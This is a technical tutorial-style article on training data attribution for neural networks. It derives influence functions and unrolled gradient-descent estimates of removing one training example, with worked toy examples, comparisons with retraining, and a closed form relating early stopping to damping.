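# Unrolling gradient descent: how linearised training dynamics trace parameter changes to single training examples

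## Training steps, removed examples and influence functions

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a trained model's behaviour back to individual training examples. Most of its methods estimate how the model would have differed if one example, or a group of them, had been left out. Retraining without the example gives the answer directly, but doing this for every example in a dataset of a million takes a million more training runs. Researchers therefore look for formulas that estimate the answer from the original run alone. One such method, unrolling, writes the final model as the result of all the training steps in turn and differentiates through them. An older method, the influence function, is calculated at the final parameters, without using the steps that led to them.

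### A training step and the shape of the loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list of them. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all N training examples low. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small step the opposite way. At step t it draws a batch of B examples and makes the update

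θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ),

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. One full pass through the data is an epoch, and most training runs last for several.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes from place to place, which matters as much as the gradient itself. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its average loss is 5a² + 0.05b². The loss surface is a long, narrow valley with steep walls in the a direction and an almost level floor along b. The gradient is (10a, 0.1b), so the Hessian has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two numbers are its eigenvalues, and they give the curvature across the valley and along it. In a real network, the steep and flat directions do not line up with single parameters, but the Hessian still has a set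 of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature. The loss curves upwards in a direction whose eigenvalue is positive, does not curve where it is zero, and curves downwards where it is negative, as on a ridge.

One gradient descent step in this valley, using the full average loss and a learning rate of 0.1, reduces a to zero and shrinks b by 1%. A displacement across the valley therefore vanishes at once, while one along the floor lasts for hundreds of steps. Networks have very few steep directions. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), the number of directions in which the loss climbs markedly around a minimum is roughly the number of classes minus one. A ten-class classifier therefore has about nine, however many parameters it has.

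### Three versions of the question

"The effect of removing z" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement over attribution methods comes from mixing them up.

In statistics, the effect of removing a training example z has usually meant the change in the optimum. If the average loss has a single lowest point, the effect is how far that point moves when z is dropped from the average, and it doesn't depend on the path training took.

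The effect of removing an example z can also mean the change in one specific training run. This trajectory-specific effect is the difference in parameters between the original run and a rerun that deletes the gradient of z wherever it occurred but keeps the initial parameters, the data order and all other randomness the same. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) named it SGD-influence in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. It is defined at every step, even when the model is far from any optimum.

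Finally, it can mean the average change over many runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the mean output of models trained without z minus the mean output of models trained with z, where each mean is taken over many random initialisations and data orders.

For a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the three agree once training has reached that point. For neural networks they differ, because training on the same data with a different random seed yields a different network. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any attribution method into two terms. The first is the squared distance between the method's prediction and the average output over seeds, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the output across seeds,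 which no method can reduce because the data don't cause it. Fixing the seed sets that variance to zero but makes the problem harder in one respect. A method that is perfect for single runs also gives the average effect if its predictions are averaged over seeds, but a method that is perfect for the average may fail on every single run.

Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, which the average prediction does not show. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. In a small regression task from the paper, removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the mean only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs, so ranking points by their effect on the mean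 would have missed it.

In each version, the quantity of interest is usually some output f, such as the loss on a test example. To first order, the change in f is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. A training example can therefore change the parameters a lot without changing a given prediction.

### The classical answer

For linear regression, statisticians had an exact solution by the 1970s. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used it to measure how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation goes. Let X be the table of predictor values, x the row that belongs to the observation, and r its residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value. Deleting the observation changes the coefficients by

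−(XᵀX)⁻¹ x r / (1 − v), with v = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Everything in this expression comes from the original fit. The number v is the observation's leverage, which depends only on the predictors. Cook's example used data on US employment and six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, yet deleting it barely changed the coefficients. Deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, although neither its residual nor its leverage was the largest.

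Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) explains that an observation far from the centre of the data has more leverage if it lies in a direction where the predictors vary little. The squared-error loss has low curvature along such a direction, and few other observations constrain the coefficients there.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the more general version of this idea into modern machine learning. Add a small extra weight ε on the example z, so that the quantity to minimise becomes the average loss plus ε·ℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum the total gradient is zero. Now expand that gradient around the old minimum, where the gradient of the average loss was already zero. If g is the gradient of the loss on z, H the Hessian of the average loss and Δ the shift in the parameters, what remains to first order is HΔ + εg = 0,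 and so Δ = −εH⁻¹g. Removing z altogether means setting ε to −1/N, which gives

change in parameters ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹g.

This is the classical influence function. Koh and Liang write it with a minus sign because they consider adding weight to an example rather than removing it. The shift has a positive inner product with g, so to first order the loss on the removed example rises. The inverse Hessian divides each component of g by the curvature in its direction. In the two-parameter valley, with 100 training examples and g = (1, 1), the optimum moves by 0.001 across the valley and by 0.1 along the floor.

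For squared error, the first-order estimate (1/N) H⁻¹g equals Cook's exact answer without the factor 1/(1 − v), where v is the deleted observation's leverage. The factor arises because deleting the observation also changes the Hessian, which the first-order estimate ignores. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, so with 10 coefficients and 1,000 observations the estimate is typically about 1% too small. For an observation with leverage 0.5, the estimate is half the true change.

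Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes. They then tried a small convolutional network that had not converged and whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. After they corrected the Hessian, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Two choices in this second test made close agreement more likely: it covered the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, and retraining started from the already trained parameters rather than from scratch.

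### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires a single optimum, a training run that has reached it, and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang guaranteed the single optimum and the invertible Hessian by assuming that the loss is strictly convex and that the Hessian's eigenvalues are all positive. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions, but neural networks usually do not. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) still lists the violations as open theoretical concerns for language models.

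**A unique optimum.** A network often has more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. In the valley, this corresponds to lowering the curvature along b to zero. Every point on the floor is then an optimum, and gradient descent ends at the value of b it started from. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained from scratch without z and one trained onwards from the old solution without z can therefore settle at different optima, and that the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the old one.

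Developers commonly stop training before it converges, to save computation or, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also notes, to avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero at the final parameters, so the derivation of influence functions can't drop that term. The effect of removing an example z is also harder to measure, because if training continues from those parameters without z, much of the change comes from the additional training.

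The influence function formula needs an invertible Hessian because it divides by zero along a flat direction. Along a direction of negative curvature, it gives a shift opposite in sign to the one that further gradient steps would produce. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that a Hessian without zero eigenvalues is enough, even without strict convexity, if the task is to find nearby parameters at which the gradient keeps its final value. The formula is then valid, but for a different question, since no actual training run stops by that rule.

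*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the two modifications researchers usually make to the Hessian in practice. The first replaces it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the network's second derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The second, damping, adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. In the two-parameter valley, a damping constant of 0.1 would barely change the predicted shift across the valley, but it would halve the predicted shift along the floor, where removing the example has its largest effect.

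Bae, Ng and colleagues worked out that the repaired formula estimates the solution to a modified problem, which raises the loss on z while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and to its parameters. They deleted randomly chosen training examples from MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the changes from three procedures. For a small fully connected network, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining from the original initialisation, 0.22 with training onwards from the final parameters, and 0.98 with solving the modified problem. For ResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Each experiment deleted only 20 examples, so the exact values of the low correlations are unreliable. But sampling can't explain the wide gap between them and the correlations for the modified problem. The low correlations don't contradict the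 0.86 reported by Koh and Liang, who tested only the examples with the largest predicted influence. A randomly chosen example usually has a tiny effect, which other differences between the runs easily hide.

Bae, Lin and colleagues observe that the formula also doesn't account for when an example appeared in training, because it uses only the final parameters. Two examples with the same gradient at the end of training receive the same score, even if the network trained on one only in the first epoch of a long run and on the other in the last batch. Unrolling does account for this timing, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the inverse-Hessian formula approximates unrolling when training is long enough.

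### Checking predictions by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests an example's effect by training the model again without it and comparing the results. When all randomness is fixed, one additional run gives the exact effect for that training trajectory. Hara and colleagues did this for every example in training sets of 200.

The average effect is much harder to measure. Bae, Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the noise from changing the seed often exceeded the effect of removing one example, so that even the "true" value was unreliable. Removing many examples at once produces a larger signal. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced, uses this:

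1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a chosen test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and recorded outputs, and average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Adding up the scores of individual examples is natural for influence functions and unrolling, because a first-order prediction is linear in the weights of the examples. Adding fails when examples are redundant. If a dataset contains two copies of an image, removing either one may have almost no effect, while removing both has a large one.

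Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable score. Averaging over seeds multiplies that number. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 100 subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, for a total of 2,000 training runs for one benchmark.

Because the LDS compares only rankings, a method can score well even when its predictions are the wrong size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two established methods to plot them beside the true losses. The score also depends on whether the random seed varies during retraining. Bae, Lin and colleagues compare predictions with an average over seeds, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom hold the seed fixed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed at random, Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for their own method and about 0.25 for earlier ones. Part of that gap may arise because the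 earlier methods are designed to predict the average model but were scored on a single run.

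## How one skipped example becomes a product of update matrices

### Two runs side by side

Unrolling uses only the original run to predict the trajectory-specific effect of removing an example. A model with one parameter θ shows how. It predicts y as xθ, its loss is ½(xθ − y)², and it trains on three examples (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch contains one example, in the order listed. A second run skips the first example but is otherwise identical.

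| Step | Example | Original run | Run without the first example | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.26 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 0.534 | 0.48 | −0.054 |

The gradient on an example is x(xθ − y). At step 1 it equals −1, so the parameter rises from 0 to 0.1 in the original run and stays at 0 in the run that skips the example. The deviation, the skipping run's parameter minus the original's, is −0.1.

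From step 2 onwards both runs train on the same examples, yet the deviation keeps changing. For the example (2, 1), the second derivative of the loss is x² = 4. The run that lags by 0.1 therefore has a gradient that is lower by 0.4, takes a step that is longer by 0.04, and makes up 40% of its lag. For (1, 3) the second derivative is 1, and the run makes up 10% of what is left. Altogether,

−0.1 × (1 − 0.1·4) × (1 − 0.1·1) = −0.054.

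Every factor in this product comes from the original run. The first is the learning rate times the gradient of the example skipped in the second run. Each later factor is the identity matrix minus the learning rate times the Hessian of the loss on the example used at that step.

### The exact recursion

With many parameters, the curvatures become Hessians and the factors become matrices. Let θₜ be the parameters of the original run at step t, θ′ₜ those of the run without example j, and δₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ the deviation. Both runs start from the same parameters, so δ₀ = 0. The original run makes the usual SGD update, which sums the gradients of the whole batch. The other run makes the update

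θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ′ₜ),

where the sum leaves out j. To make the two sums cover the same examples, add the gradient of j to the second one and take it away again. Subtracting the original update from the update without j then gives

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − (η/B) Σ [∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ′ₜ) − ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θₜ)] + (η/B) gⱼ(θ′ₜ).

The sum now covers the whole batch, and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j. The last term appears only at steps whose batch contains j.

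Each square bracket compares the gradient of one example at two different settings of the parameters. Let H̄ₜ be the Hessian of the batch loss averaged along the straight line from θₜ to θ′ₜ. Multiplying H̄ₜ by δₜ gives the exact change in the batch gradient, just as average speed multiplied by time gives the exact distance. The recursion becomes

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH̄ₜ) δₜ + (η/B) gⱼ(θ′ₜ).

This is still exact. The proof by Hara and colleagues uses the Hessian at a single point between the two runs instead of an average. Such a point always exists for one parameter, but with several parameters, each component of the gradient may need a different point. Using the average leaves the rest of their argument unchanged.

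*DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) uses the averaged Hessian to speed up retraining after deletions. It saves the parameters and gradients of the original run. During the new run, it estimates the product of H̄ₜ and δₜ from how gradients changed at a few earlier steps, and computes the exact full gradient only at intervals. This made retraining up to 6.5 times faster with negligible loss of accuracy, but every new deletion still needs another run.

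### Replacing the second run by the first

The exact recursion is of no use for prediction, because both H̄ₜ and gⱼ(θ′ₜ) depend on the run without j. The approximation enters here. Hara and colleagues replace H̄ₜ by Hₜ, the batch Hessian at the original parameters, and gⱼ(θ′ₜ) by gⱼ(θₜ), the gradient that the original run computed anyway:

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) δₜ + (η/B) gⱼ(θₜ).

The matrix in brackets is the update matrix. Using it in this way requires several assumptions.

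The loss must have second derivatives. Strictly speaking, many networks fail this condition, including the one Hara and colleagues tested, which used ReLU units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, which puts kinks in the loss. A run will hardly ever land exactly on a kink, but the two runs can end up on opposite sides of one, and the Hessian on one side gives no information about the loss on the other.

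The deviation must also stay small. If the Hessian changes smoothly, the difference between H̄ₜ and Hₜ is proportional to the deviation. This difference is multiplied by the deviation, so each step adds an error proportional to the deviation's square. Later steps carry these errors forward, which is why Hara and colleagues' error bound for non-convex losses grows with the length of training.

Apart from the skipped example, both runs must see the same data in the same order. In supervised learning, a researcher can ensure this by fixing the random seed. This is impossible in online reinforcement learning, because the model collects its training data by acting, and a model trained without one sample will act differently. *RL-IF* (2026) applies the same derivation to that setting and obtains a recursion with two channels, one for the change in the parameters, as above, and one for the change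 in the data that the altered model then samples.

Finally, the recursion assumes that the run without j still divides by B, although its batch contains only B − 1 examples. Hara and colleagues define the second run in this way, and so do Bae, Lin and colleagues. Wu and colleagues divide by the number of examples that remain, which raises the weight of all the others. The first deviation is then

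(η/(B − 1)) (gⱼ − ḡ)

instead of (η/B) gⱼ, where ḡ is the average gradient of the full batch. An example whose gradient equals the batch average has no immediate effect under this convention, while under the other it has the same immediate effect as any example with that gradient. In the one-parameter model the choice makes no difference, because its batches hold one example and the second run skips the whole step either way.

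### The product formula

Suppose that training lasts for m steps and uses example j once, at step k. The deviation is zero up to that point. Step k then creates a deviation of (η/B) gⱼ(θₖ), which is exact because the two runs have not yet separated. Every later step multiplies it by an update matrix Uₜ = I − ηHₜ, so that

δₘ ≈ (η/B) Uₘ₋₁ Uₘ₋₂ ⋯ Uₖ₊₁ gⱼ(θₖ).

This is Hara and colleagues' estimate of SGD-influence for one epoch. The matrices act from right to left, in the order of the training steps. The order matters because Hessians from different batches generally have different eigenvectors, so rearranging the matrices would change the product. If the learning rate changes during training, each η is the rate at its own step.

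Skipping the example at step k gives the same parameters at step k + 1 as training on it and then adding the displacement (η/B) gⱼ(θₖ). The product describes how the remaining training changes that displacement. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this equivalence holds only because the SGD update is linear in the gradient. It fails for optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each gradient using past gradients.

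Later examples shrink the displacement most if their loss has high curvature in its direction, as with (2, 1) in the one-parameter model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is trained on a text about quantum computing early in training. The text's influence fades if many similar texts follow, since the model could learn the same things from them, and lasts if few do.

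Wang and colleagues credit Hara and colleagues with first using the product formula in data attribution. They add that several other fields, including continual learning, which studies models trained on one task after another, derived similar products independently.

Most training runs use an example more than once. For K epochs, Hara and colleagues apply the one-epoch formula to each use separately and add up the results:

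δₘ ≈ Σ (η/B) Uₘ₋₁ Uₘ₋₂ ⋯ Uₖ₊₁ gⱼ(θₖ),

where the sum runs over all the steps k at which the batch contained j. Each term starts with the gradient at its own step and passes through only the update matrices that come after it. Wang and colleagues do not add the terms up. They define the effect of an example as the effect of deleting it from one particular step, so an example used in five epochs has five separate effects. For models that see each example only once, as many large language models do, the two definitions agree.

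### What goes wrong when the example returns

For the one-parameter model, the product formula was exact after one epoch. The loss is quadratic, so its second derivative is the same everywhere, and replacing H̄ₜ with Hₜ introduces no error. The missed gradient was also exact, because the two runs still had the same parameters when the second run skipped the example.

Now let the first example return at step 4. The original run, at 0.534, has a gradient of −0.466 and moves to 0.5806. The other run skips the example again and stays at 0.48, so the true deviation is −0.1006. The sum formula has two terms:

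- The first use contributes −0.054 × 0.9 = −0.0486, because the old deviation passes through one more update matrix.
- The second use contributes 0.1 × (−0.466) = −0.0466.

Together they give −0.0952, which is about 5% too small in magnitude. The error comes from the factor 0.9, which describes how training both runs on (1, 1) would bring them closer together. Only one run trains on (1, 1) at step 4, so the old deviation of −0.054 should carry over unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.9 shrinks it by 0.1 × 0.054 = 0.0054, which is exactly the error.

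The terms −0.0486 and −0.0466 are the exact effects of deleting the example only in the first epoch and only in the second, respectively. Their sum leaves out the interaction between the two deletions.

### Removing an example and reducing its weight

Bae, Lin and colleagues derive the same sum by another route, which explains why the interaction is missing. Give example j a weight w in every batch that contains it, so that w = 1 is the original run and w = 0 is removal. The final parameters then depend on w. Differentiating the update rule with respect to w, at w = 1, gives

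dθₜ₊₁/dw = (I − ηHₜ) dθₜ/dw − (η/B) gⱼ(θₜ).

The first term arises because a change in w has already moved the parameters before step t. The second arises because w multiplies the gradient of j directly. Apart from the sign, this is the approximate recursion for the deviation, so the sum formula is exactly −dθₘ/dw, the rate at which the final parameters change as the weight of the example begins to fall. Using the formula to predict the effect of removing the example means assuming that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

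In the one-parameter model, that assumption is easy to check. After three steps θ = 0.48 + 0.054w, a straight line, so the rate is constant and the prediction exact. After the fourth step

θ = 0.48 + 0.106w − 0.0054w².

The squared term appears because w multiplies a gradient that already depends on w through the first use. The slope at w = 1 is 0.0952, as the formula gives, while removing the example (taking w from 1 to 0) lowers θ by 0.1006. The prediction is more accurate for smaller changes in weight. Halving the weight lowers θ by 0.04895, and the formula predicts 0.0476. This error is a quarter of the error for removal because the error grows with the square of the change in weight. Doubling the weight, which is equivalent to adding a second copy of the example, raises θ by only 0.0898.

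Removing an example, nudging its weight and duplicating it have effects of different sizes. These differences matter because the ratios between the effects vary from example to example. In linear regression, they depend on the example's leverage, v. The algebra behind Cook's factor of 1/(1 − v) for removal gives a factor of 1/(1 + v) for adding a second copy. At a leverage of 0.5, duplication has only a third of the effect of removal, while at very low leverage the two are almost equal. An observation can therefore rank above another for removal and below it for duplication.

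Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measured this on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They used regularised logistic regression, which has a single optimum, so the effects can be computed to high accuracy. Ranking examples by the exact effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the exact effect of giving them more weight. The inverse-Hessian estimate also agreed less with the exact effect of added weight as that weight grew. Some of the disagreement in this experiment came from measuring different effects, so a better approximation would not have removed it. Attribution papers often attribute disagreements between methods to approximation error.

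### Keeping track of repeated removals

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulative SGD Influence Estimation for Data Attribution*, trace the error to the second of the two replacements, the one that put gⱼ(θₜ) in place of gⱼ(θ′ₜ). To first order, the two gradients differ by Hⱼδₜ, where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on example j alone. At the first use δₜ is zero and nothing is lost. At every later use the difference matters, and Shi and colleagues put it back:

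δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ + (η/B) Hⱼ) δₜ + (η/B) gⱼ(θₜ), at steps where j is in the batch.

The batch Hessian Hₜ is an average that includes Hⱼ/B, and the added term cancels that contribution exactly. The old deviation is then multiplied by the update matrix of a batch without j. Steps whose batches don't contain j are unaffected. In the one-parameter model, the factor at step 4 becomes 1 instead of 0.9, and the prediction becomes −0.054 − 0.0466 = −0.1006, which equals the true deviation.

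Luo, Ren and Barber (2023) had published the same recursion two years earlier, in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by leaving out each example in turn and testing on it. They wanted to do this without retraining the model for each of the N examples, for models whose training had not converged. For full-batch gradient descent on strongly convex losses, they prove that the recursion's error is at most of order 1/N² at every step, while the deviation it approximates is of order 1/N. With mini-batches of size B, the bound weakens to order 1/(NB).

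They also prove that if full-batch gradient descent converges, the corrected recursion converges to the result of a single Newton step, taken from the original optimum on the loss without j. Unlike the classical influence function, which inverts the Hessian of all the examples, this step inverts the Hessian of only the remaining ones. For squared error, the Newton step is exact and includes Cook's factor of 1/(1 − v).

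The simplest example of the difference is estimating an average. When one parameter θ is fitted to N numbers with the loss ½(θ − y)², the optimum is their mean, ȳ. Removing one number y moves the mean by (ȳ − y)/(N − 1). With full-batch training, the corrected recursion settles at this value, while the uncorrected sum settles at (ȳ − y)/N. This is a counterexample to a theorem in Shi and colleagues' paper, which states that the error of the uncorrected sum shrinks to zero for strongly convex losses as training continues. Here the error levels off at (ȳ − y)/(N(N − 1)).

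Luo and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 20 predictors and full-batch gradient descent. The error of the corrected recursion at convergence fell from 0.0015 with 250 examples to 0.000068 with 1,000. Early in training, the inverse-Hessian estimate was less accurate than assuming that removing an example changes nothing.

The correction requires much more computation. The uncorrected formula uses the same update matrices for every example, so a single pass back through the run is enough for the whole dataset. With the correction, the matrices differ for each example, so Shi and colleagues have to carry a separate vector for each one through all of training. This multiplies the number of Hessian-vector products, the most computationally demanding operation, by about N. To reduce the computation, they suggest applying the method only to the last layer, or making the correction only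 half of the time, chosen at random, but they concede that the computation required still limits the method's use on very large datasets.

### Comparison with retraining

In 2019, Hara and colleagues tested the sum formula on problems small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They used three binary classification tasks, with tabular data from Adult, posts from two newsgroups about computer hardware, and handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. They drew 200 random training examples from each dataset, trained a logistic regression model and a small network with two layers of eight units, and repeated everything 100 times with new random draws.

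Hara and colleagues compared the predicted and true changes in average validation loss, calculating each as the inner product of the gradient of this loss with the corresponding change in the parameters. The test therefore checks the predicted parameters, but not the additional step from parameters to loss. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of examples that a method ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. They used Koh and Liang's influence function as a baseline.

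| Data | Model | Unrolling | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | .93 | .85 |
| Newsgroups | Logistic regression | .94 | .82 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | .95 | .70 |
| Adult | Network | .75 | .54 |
| Newsgroups | Network | .45 | .37 |
| MNIST | Network | .45 | .27 |

For logistic regression, a tau of .93 to .95 means unrolling ordered about 97% of pairs correctly. For the network, it ordered about 88% correctly on Adult and 73% on the other two tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Hara and colleagues also checked how many of the 20 most influential examples each method found. For the network trained on newsgroup posts, unrolling found roughly 8 of the 20.

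The influence function was at a disadvantage in this test because the true values were trajectory-specific effects, which unrolling approximates and the influence function does not. The likely causes of the network's lower scores are a Hessian that changes more between the two runs and a learning rate that stayed at 0.1 instead of decaying. Longer training can't be the reason, because the network trained for only 100 steps, compared with 200 to 800 for logistic regression.

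Hara and colleagues then used the scores to clean data. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, removed the examples with the most harmful scores, and retrained. Test error fell by a statistically significant amount. A version that went back through only the last epoch needed less computation and did about as well as the full one. However, the retraining in this comparison also left the examples out only in the last epoch, which weakens the evidence for the shortcut.

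These early tests used very small models. By 2026, Deng and colleagues were comparing first-order unrolling with retraining on Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters.

In 2025, Shi and colleagues tested how much the correction for repeated uses helps on Hara and colleagues' three tasks, using 400 training examples and 20 runs. For logistic regression, Kendall's tau rose from .91 to .97 on the newsgroup posts and by about .01 or less on the other two tasks. For a two-layer network, it rose from .41 to .42 on Adult, from .22 to .26 on the newsgroup posts, and from .40 to .41 on MNIST, but the standard deviation across runs was .13 to .16. The improvement was clearer in the network's root-mean-square error on MNIST, which fell by 41%. Shi and colleagues also report larger gains in longer training. This is expected because each repeated use of the example adds another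 interaction that the uncorrected estimate misses.

After the correction, the rankings are close to perfect for logistic regression but still poor for the network. Repeated uses of an example therefore explain only a small part of the network's ranking errors. Most of the rest must come from the higher-order terms that any first-order expansion around the original run omits, either in the Hessians during training or in the final step from parameters to loss.

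## The closed form when the Hessian is held fixed

The sum formula contains a different chain of matrices for each use of an example, so its predictions are hard to see. If the Hessian H, the learning rate η and the example's gradient g stay constant throughout training, each chain is a power of one matrix and the sum has a closed form.

### Summing the series

In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the example, and skipping it at one step creates a displacement of (η/N) g. If h more steps follow, they turn this displacement into (η/N)(I − ηH)ʰ g. Adding up the contributions from all m steps of training gives

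δₘ ≈ (η/N) [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + ⋯ + (I − ηH)ᵐ⁻¹] g.

The bracket is a geometric series. For an ordinary number r, the sum 1 + r + ⋯ + rᵐ⁻¹ equals (1 − rᵐ)/(1 − r), and the same rule works for powers of a single matrix. Here ηH takes the place of 1 − r, the learning rate cancels, and

δₘ ≈ (1/N) (I − (I − ηH)ᵐ) H⁻¹ g.

Without the factor I − (I − ηH)ᵐ, this would be the classical influence function. The factor accounts for the finite length of training.

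Bae, Lin and colleagues reach the same expression for mini-batches by averaging over random batches. A batch contains the example B/N times on average, and each use has weight η/B, so its average weight per step is again η/N. To average the products of matrices, they treat the Hessians and gradients at different steps as independent. This is only approximately true, because consecutive steps start from nearby parameters.

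A fixed gradient is a separate assumption from a fixed Hessian. A quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere, but the gradient on each example still changes as the model learns. Suppose one parameter θ, starting at 0, learns the mean of 100 numbers by full-batch gradient descent with the loss ½(θ − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The Hessian is 1 throughout, but if the mean is 1, the gradient on an example with y = 3 moves from −3 towards −2 as θ approaches the mean.

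After 10 steps, unrolling with the actual gradients predicts that removing this example lowers θ by 0.0169. The closed form gives 0.0195 with the initial gradient, 0.0173 with the average gradient and 0.0153 with the final one. After 100 steps, unrolling and the closed form with the final gradient both give 0.0200, while the average gradient gives 0.0210. The best choice of gradient therefore depends on how long training lasts. The final gradient works best after 100 steps because each step shrinks earlier displacements by 10%, so the early gradients have almost no remaining effect.

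A linearised network, which replaces a network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters, also has a constant Hessian when trained on squared error. In ordinary networks, both the Hessian and the gradients change during training. SOURCE, an attribution method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, therefore applies the closed form to one stretch of training at a time.

### One direction at a time

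All the matrices in the closed form have the same eigenvectors as H, so each direction can be treated on its own. Along an eigenvector with curvature σ, the predicted deviation is 1/N times the component of g times

(1 − (1 − ησ)ᵐ) / σ.

The inverse Hessian alone would give 1/σ.

Each training step multiplies a displacement by 1 − ησ, so the displacement decays to zero if ησ is strictly between 0 and 2. When ησ is between 0 and 1, the displacement shrinks without changing sign. When ησ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum, so the displacement changes sign at every step as it shrinks. When ησ is above 2, the overshoot grows and training diverges. The displacement stays constant if the curvature is zero and grows if the curvature is negative.

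At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement halves in about 7 steps along a steep direction with curvature 1, and in about 693 steps along a flat direction with curvature 0.01. In a 100-step run, the last 22 steps therefore account for 90% of an example's final effect along the steep direction. Along the flat direction, the example's first use counts for 91% as much as its last. Bae, Lin and colleagues describe this as training "forgetting" the components of the parameters in steep directions and retaining those in flat ones.

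The next table gives the factors for this run of 100 steps. Its last column adds a damping constant of 0.1 to the curvature.

| Curvature σ | Unrolled factor | Inverse Hessian, 1/σ | Damped inverse, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 10 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 | 11.1 |

In directions of high curvature, unrolling and the inverse Hessian agree. At a curvature of 0.01, the inverse Hessian overstates the effect about tenfold, because it gives the shift that training would produce only after thousands of steps. The unrolled factor is at most ηm, which is 10 here, when the curvature is non-negative. At a curvature of −0.01, the inverse Hessian has the wrong sign.

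These differences can change which example looks more influential. Suppose one example has a gradient of 1 along the direction with curvature 1, and another has a gradient of 0.1 along the direction with curvature 0.01. Removing the second example moves the parameters ten times as far as removing the first according to the inverse Hessian, but slightly less far according to the unrolled factor.

### Why stopping early acts like damping

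The damping constant of 0.1 in the table is 1/(ηm), where η is the learning rate and m is the number of steps. With this choice, the damped inverse has the same limits as the unrolled factor, 1/σ in steep directions and ηm in flat ones. In between, it is lower than the unrolled factor, by at most 23% when the learning rate is small.

Bae, Lin and colleagues conclude that unrolling a run with a constant Hessian and gradient gives approximately a damped influence function. Researchers usually tune the damping constant by hand, but here it can be derived from the training run. For instance, a damping constant of 0.001 corresponds to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the learning rate varies, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces ηm.

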